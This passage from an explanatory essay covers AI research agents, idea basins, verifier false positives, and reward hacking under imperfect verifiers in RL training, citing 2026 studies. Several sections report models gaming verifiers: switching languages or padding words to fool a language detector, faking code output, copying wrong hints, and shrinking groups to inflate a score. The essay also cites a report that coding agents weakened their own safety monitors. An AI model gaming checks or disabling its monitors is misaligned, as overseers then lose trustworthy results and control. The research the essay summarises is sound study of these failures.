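*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, shows how easily this can happen even with capable models. The researchers started eight runs of the same agent on the same programming task. The best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained wide after much more computing. To see where each run had searched, they had a language model compare the submitted programs in threes and judge which of two took an approach more similar to the third. They used these judgements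 to draw a map that places similar approaches close together. Most runs stayed in one region, which the researchers call an idea basin. The map depends on a model's judgements, but across five tasks it agreed with 85% of the comparisons held out for checking, where chance would give 50%.

Cai and colleagues' remedy starts with four agents and continues with the best one. After using a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, it makes four copies of the current work and clears the conversation behind it. An agent explores from each copy for about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues. They tested this on 13 tasks, with runs of up to 107 hours, but tested clearing and copying separately on only 11 of them. The table shows average scores on a scale from the worst result to the best. Every method used the same amount of compute.

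| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | – |
| Clearing the conversation only | – | 0.55 |
| Copying only | – | 0.57 |
| Copying and clearing | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four copies stayed near the old approach. The fourth copy's first submission moved about ten times as far as any single run had moved in one step after its early phase, and it led to a much better solution. The agent had been able to find the better approach all along, but its earlier reasoning had kept it from looking there.

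This helps a fast agent with mediocre judgement, provided it can already do part of the task. Cai and colleagues had three small models solve logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Separate runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. When the puzzle was far too hard, all the runs failed in much the same way, so choosing the best of them would have gained almost nothing.

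### Experiments that take hours

Chandran and colleagues ran the autoresearch loop on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. In one, an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. In the other, it took 6 to 52 minutes on one. Over a twelve-week campaign with more than 220 experiments, they observed several failures that had not mattered in Karpathy's five-minute runs:

- The agent wasted experiments on technical faults. In one run, 11 of 30 failed because the scoring program exceeded its ten-minute limit.
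- It repeated known failures. It tried training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this didn't work and told it not to try again.
- It kept making tiny changes to an exhausted idea.
- It ignored cost, and treated a 15-hour experiment as no more serious than a 30-minute one.
- It never questioned the score. In the faster system, it improved a measure of how similar the books in a group were by making the groups smaller, until many contained a single book.

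More experiments can only make the last failure worse. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that in safety research, agents can take over tasks with a numeric score, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

In the slower system, the score was how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. The agent working alone soon stalled, and the larger gains came after the team added two more agents.

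| Set-up | Best score | Relative to hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned by engineers | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agent that could change only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Agent that could rewrite all the code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With a second agent to repair code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With a third agent to criticise the direction | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The critic stepped in only when progress had stopped. Its most useful message began, "The gap is not a modeling problem—it is an input representation problem." Until then, the researching agent had been recombining compressed data about each book. After the message, it built a description of which books customers bought together, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The final score of 6.90% came from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average across those dates was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the hand-tuned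 score.

The set-ups ran one after another in a single campaign, so the later ones also benefited from earlier discoveries. The researching agent did most of the work and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model. The repairer and the critic ran on the stronger Opus 4.6, which was used for judgement at the few points where a mistake would waste many hours.

The campaign also somewhat supports Karpathy's reply to his AutoML critics, since being allowed to rewrite code let the agent beat the engineers' result. But in the faster system, an agent limited to settings and architecture doubled the hand-tuned score, so this freedom isn't always necessary. The agent also sometimes looked beyond its task. During an unrelated experiment in the slower system, it noticed that about 83% of the catalogue was missing from the recommendations and, without being asked, wrote a method that included those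 books.

### Judging proposals before the results

Several benchmarks test taste by asking models to choose between ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

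The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost every model scored within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. The benchmark also measures only agreement with researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

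*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers later published. The models matched research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Published work is an imperfect standard, because a good idea may be one that nobody else has had.

Kanke instead ran all 415 proposed experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, working once as a single agent and once as a team. The models predicted the results and ranked the experiments before separate agents carried them out. Three models then judged the outcomes.

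The agents' top choice was the most valuable of the five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals. There was no human comparison, so people might not have done better.

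Poor ranking matters little when experiments are this cheap. Proposing and running all five cost a single agent $15 on average, so an agent could simply run them all. The quality of the proposals matters more, and a small model came surprisingly close on that measure. The table compares teams of agents, each of which proposed 35 experiments. "Useful" means sound, valuable and not already in the literature.

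| Model | Useful experiments per five | Cost per five | Useful experiments per $100 | Non-obvious ideas beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 2.0 | $8.10 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | $13.20 | 28 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.9 | $46.10 | 6 | 4 |

At equal cost, Luna, the small model, produced almost as many useful experiments as GPT-6.1 Sol and four times as many as Fable, but only about half as many non-obvious ideas as GPT-6.1 Sol. Strong models wrote the code for all the models, which removed one of Luna's disadvantages. More attempts therefore made up for lower capability fairly well for obvious next steps, but less well for ideas that few researchers would have listed.

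### Judgement as a saving in experiments

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared human experts and AI agents on open-ended machine-learning tasks. The agents of the time scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts improved more with extra time and overtook them. The agents chose the experiments and wrote the code, so a high score could come from good judgement about which experiments to run or from fast programming.

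TasteVal separates the two and has much newer results. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts up to 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours in total on each of eight tasks, then compared each model with the best expert on the task. If a model needs half as much GPU time as the expert to reach the same score, its compute multiplier is 2.

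| Model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts, so the human lead on longer tasks in RE-Bench no longer holds in general. The uncertainty range for its multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The multiplier measures how soon the better researcher reaches the worse one's final result, so it doesn't show how much faster the worse one's experiments must run for it to catch up. An expert needed an estimated 7% of o1's computing to match o1's final score, but o1 might level off below the expert's score even if its experiments ran 14 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn saw older models such as o1 level off, as they mostly tuned the settings of their first working solution. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first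 30 hours of GPU time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Thinking longer can partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the result was also compatible with no gain. The model began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. A fast model could do the same while it waits for slow experiments.

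Clear scores also helped. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the model had to build its own measure of progress, and the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but its direction fits the idea that a good score reduces the need for the researcher's own judgement. Opus 4.5 often tested itself on data taken from its own training set, and those results predicted the real score poorly.

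Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so within 40 hours of GPU time on one task, good taste mostly meant choosing and combining known methods well.

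## What happens when the check makes mistakes

The verifier for the date bug has made no mistakes so far, but real tests do make mistakes because they cover only some inputs. A patch might handle 29 February correctly only in the years that the two leap-day tests use. It would pass all 202 tests, and the library would still crash in other years. A wrong attempt that the verifier accepts is called a false positive.

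Suppose the verifier accepts every correct patch and a share f of the wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first accepted patch. Each attempt is correct with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − f) it is wrong and the verifier rejects it, so the agent starts over. If S is the chance that the first accepted patch is correct, then S = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)S, which gives

S = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

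The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make the agent more likely to find a patch the verifier accepts, but they do not make that patch more likely to be correct.

| Share of wrong patches accepted (f) | Weak agent (2%) | Strong agent (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 67.1% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 29.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 87.0% |

The weak agent writes 49 wrong patches for every correct one, and the strong agent writes only 1.5, so the same verifier has far more chances to accept a wrong patch from the weak agent. If f is above about 3%, the weak agent's accepted patches are correct less often than a single unchecked patch from the strong agent. To be as reliable as the strong agent is at f = 1%, the weak agent would need a verifier with f = 0.03%. False positives also make the weak agent look faster than it is. At f = 1%, it takes 34 attempts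 on average to get an accepted patch but 50 to get a correct one.

Rejecting correct patches does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, it only makes the agent take longer. But if f is 1% and the verifier also rejects half of the correct patches, the weak agent's S falls from 67% to 51%, because wrong patches get more chances to be accepted first.

### Weaker models and incomplete tests

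Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and the researchers then ran the accepted solutions on much larger test suites. One accepted solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because their lists contained only whole numbers.

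The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some models' accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. At least part of the result may have a simpler explanation. According to the formula, even if every model's wrong solutions passed the tests equally often, a larger share of a weaker model's accepted solutions would be wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the limit, but weak evidence that a weak model's errors are harder to catch. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and it would not have shown up if the original tests had been used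 for the final score, as they were for Brown and colleagues' 56% on SWE-bench Lite.

False positives also change how many attempts are worth making. Suppose a correct patch is worth 1 and an accepted wrong patch costs c. On a single task, the balance of correct and wrong patches among the accepted ones stays the same however long the agent continues, so trying is worthwhile only if

c < p / (f(1 − p)).

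At f = 1%, the weak agent is worth using if the harm from a wrong patch is less than about twice the benefit of a correct one. For the strong agent, the threshold is 67 times the benefit.

Over a set of tasks, the balance gets worse with more attempts, because the tasks that remain are hard and more of their accepted solutions are wrong. With c = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though they treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty for errors, the best number was zero. It varied between models for reasons they could not identify. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which could therefore use many more attempts when the penalty was low.

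### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's error is random if it does not depend on the patch's contents, and systematic if the same kind of patch always gets the same wrong verdict. Repeating the check helps only with random errors. If each run of the tests had an independent 1% chance of accepting a wrong patch, requiring two passes would lower f to 0.01%, and 99.5% of the weak agent's accepted patches would be correct. Accepting a patch that works only for the tested years is a systematic error, because the patch would pass every time.

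Random errors also do limited harm in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on

J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted.

If J is above zero, their theory predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect verifier but takes roughly 1/J times as many steps. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3), so training takes about twice as long. If J is below zero, the theory predicts that training makes the model worse. The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial random errors, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Faster feedback can therefore make up for random errors as long as J is above zero.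 At a J of 0.5, doubling the number of updates per hour would offset the slowdown.

Faster feedback cannot reliably make up for a verifier's systematic mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where they could always calculate the true answer. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built particular errors into the verifier.

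| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the two models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

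Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse. A verifier that accepted nearly right answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every attempt then got the same score, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but a model rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up the code's output, and training then discouraged the real calculations.

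The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In one test, the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the final accuracy was lower. So a developer who measures f before training does not know what it will be later or how much harm it will do. The program that scheduled only three of 300 transactions and the exploits that Anthropic's automated researchers found also relied on systematic errors.

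### How training spreads accepted errors

An agent's f on the date bug stays the same while its weights are fixed, but training changes it. A wrong patch that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct one, so the update makes both more likely.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training with a verifier that makes mistakes makes a model worse. Let a be the share of attempts the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, the share of correct attempts is a(1 − q). Training on the verifier's scores tends to raise a, but q can rise too. If a goes from 50% to 80% while q goes from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises, but correct attempts fall from 35% to 32%.

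Wrong attempts that pass the check contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all passing attempts, so a larger share tends to grow faster. How fast it grows also depends on what else the model is learning. On the date bug, learning to treat 29 February as a special case might help the agent write a general fix, but it might help even more with writing a shortcut that handles only the tested years.

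In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted attempts that were wrong at the start. At 10%, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. If f is 1% on the date bug, 33% of the weak agent's accepted patches are wrong before training, compared with 1.5% of the strong agent's. The thresholds would be different for a real coding agent, but the weak agent would still start in a worse position.

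Moya and colleagues also prove that the training records alone cannot guarantee that anyone will detect the problem. The records contain the prompts, the attempts, the verifier's scores and everything calculated from them. They would look the same whether the accepted attempts were correct or not, so collecting more scores from the same verifier does not help. Someone needs to check separately which attempts are correct, for example by reading the patches.

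They then tested the theory on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the full reward. Before RL, they had trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

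The researchers designed this task to elicit this failure, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the effect. But the result shows that a model can fail without any sign of it in its score. Faster feedback would have produced the same model sooner. If a round took six minutes, 20 rounds would take two hours. If faster checks cut each round to one minute, they would take 20 minutes, leaving less time for anyone to notice the failure.

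### Rubric rewards and model size

For questions without a single right answer, trainers often use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap verifier, then checked the results with a panel of three stronger models that played no part in training.

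Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The verifier had often given credit when the response met only part of a criterion or only implied a point.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the rejected share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so greater capability did not protect a model from learning the verifier's weaknesses. All three also ended with similar scores from the training verifier, although the panel rated the larger models higher. By the training score alone, the smallest model would have seemed to catch up with one more than four times its size. The researchers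 ran each training set-up only once, but the pattern was the same at every size.

### Better checks and their costs

One remedy is to combine several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Weaver, a method that uses up to 33 openly available models to judge each answer. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another, and needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. It drops the least useful judges, gives more weight to the more accurate ones and picks the answer with the best combined score. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

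| Model and method | Answers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 1 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote | 100 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver | 100 | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, perfect verifier | 100 | 91.9% |
| o3-mini, first answer | 1 | 86.7% |

Weaver therefore recovered most of the gain a perfect verifier would have given, and let the weaker model match o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. With Weaver, an 8-billion-parameter Llama using judges no larger than itself also reached 70.0%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model's first answers.

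The judging takes a lot of computation, about 35 exaFLOPs (35 billion billion calculations) for the 100 answers to one question. The researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate the combined score, which cut this to about 1 exaFLOP and kept 98.2% of the accuracy on one set of science questions. These figures imply a reduction of about 97%, though the paper also reports 99.97%.

Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added judge helped less than the one before, partly because the judges shared biases on hard questions. They used Weaver only to choose among answers from a fixed model. A model trained on Weaver's scores could learn to exploit the judges' shared biases.

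A single stronger verifier also helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the number of wrongly credited criteria fell to about a seventh. The panel still rejected 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria, but this share no longer rose during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger one kept improving and reached 0.316. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why trainers still use weak verifiers.

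Even a strong verifier can't fix a bad rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the medical model trained with the stronger verifier to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model learned to write longer, more complete answers that contained more false claims.

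Held-out checks, such as the panel and HealthBench, can show when to stop training. The panel requires three frontier models to grade every response, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't need this grading. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrank while training was improving the model, and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Signals like this can be useful warnings, though Moya and colleagues' proof rules out a guarantee from them.

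Training can also use a more accurate check for some of its steps. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at one step in ten, the runs that had stopped improving mostly recovered, though they improved more slowly. The run that had collapsed needed it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger words but combined them with correct reasoning.

Moya and colleagues instead audited individual accepted answers to find out whether they were really correct. Their method then makes the errors found by audits less likely without slowing the growth in accepted answers. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Audits also depend on agents leaving the checks in place. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI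 reported in October 2026 that some of its coding agents had weakened their own monitoring, possibly because they followed instructions overzealously.

A slow, accurate check adds much less time when the agent only makes repeated attempts, because only patches that pass the fast check need it. At f = 1%, about 3% of the weak agent's patches pass the library's tests, so a 50-minute second check would add an average of 90 seconds to each six-minute attempt. If it caught nine in ten of the false positives, the share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 67% to 95%.

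In training, this advantage shrinks as the agent improves, because the fast check accepts more of its patches. Sixty copies of the agent make 600 attempts an hour. Once nearly all of those pass, auditing a quarter of them means running the 50-minute check on about 150 patches an hour, which would keep 125 test machines busy.
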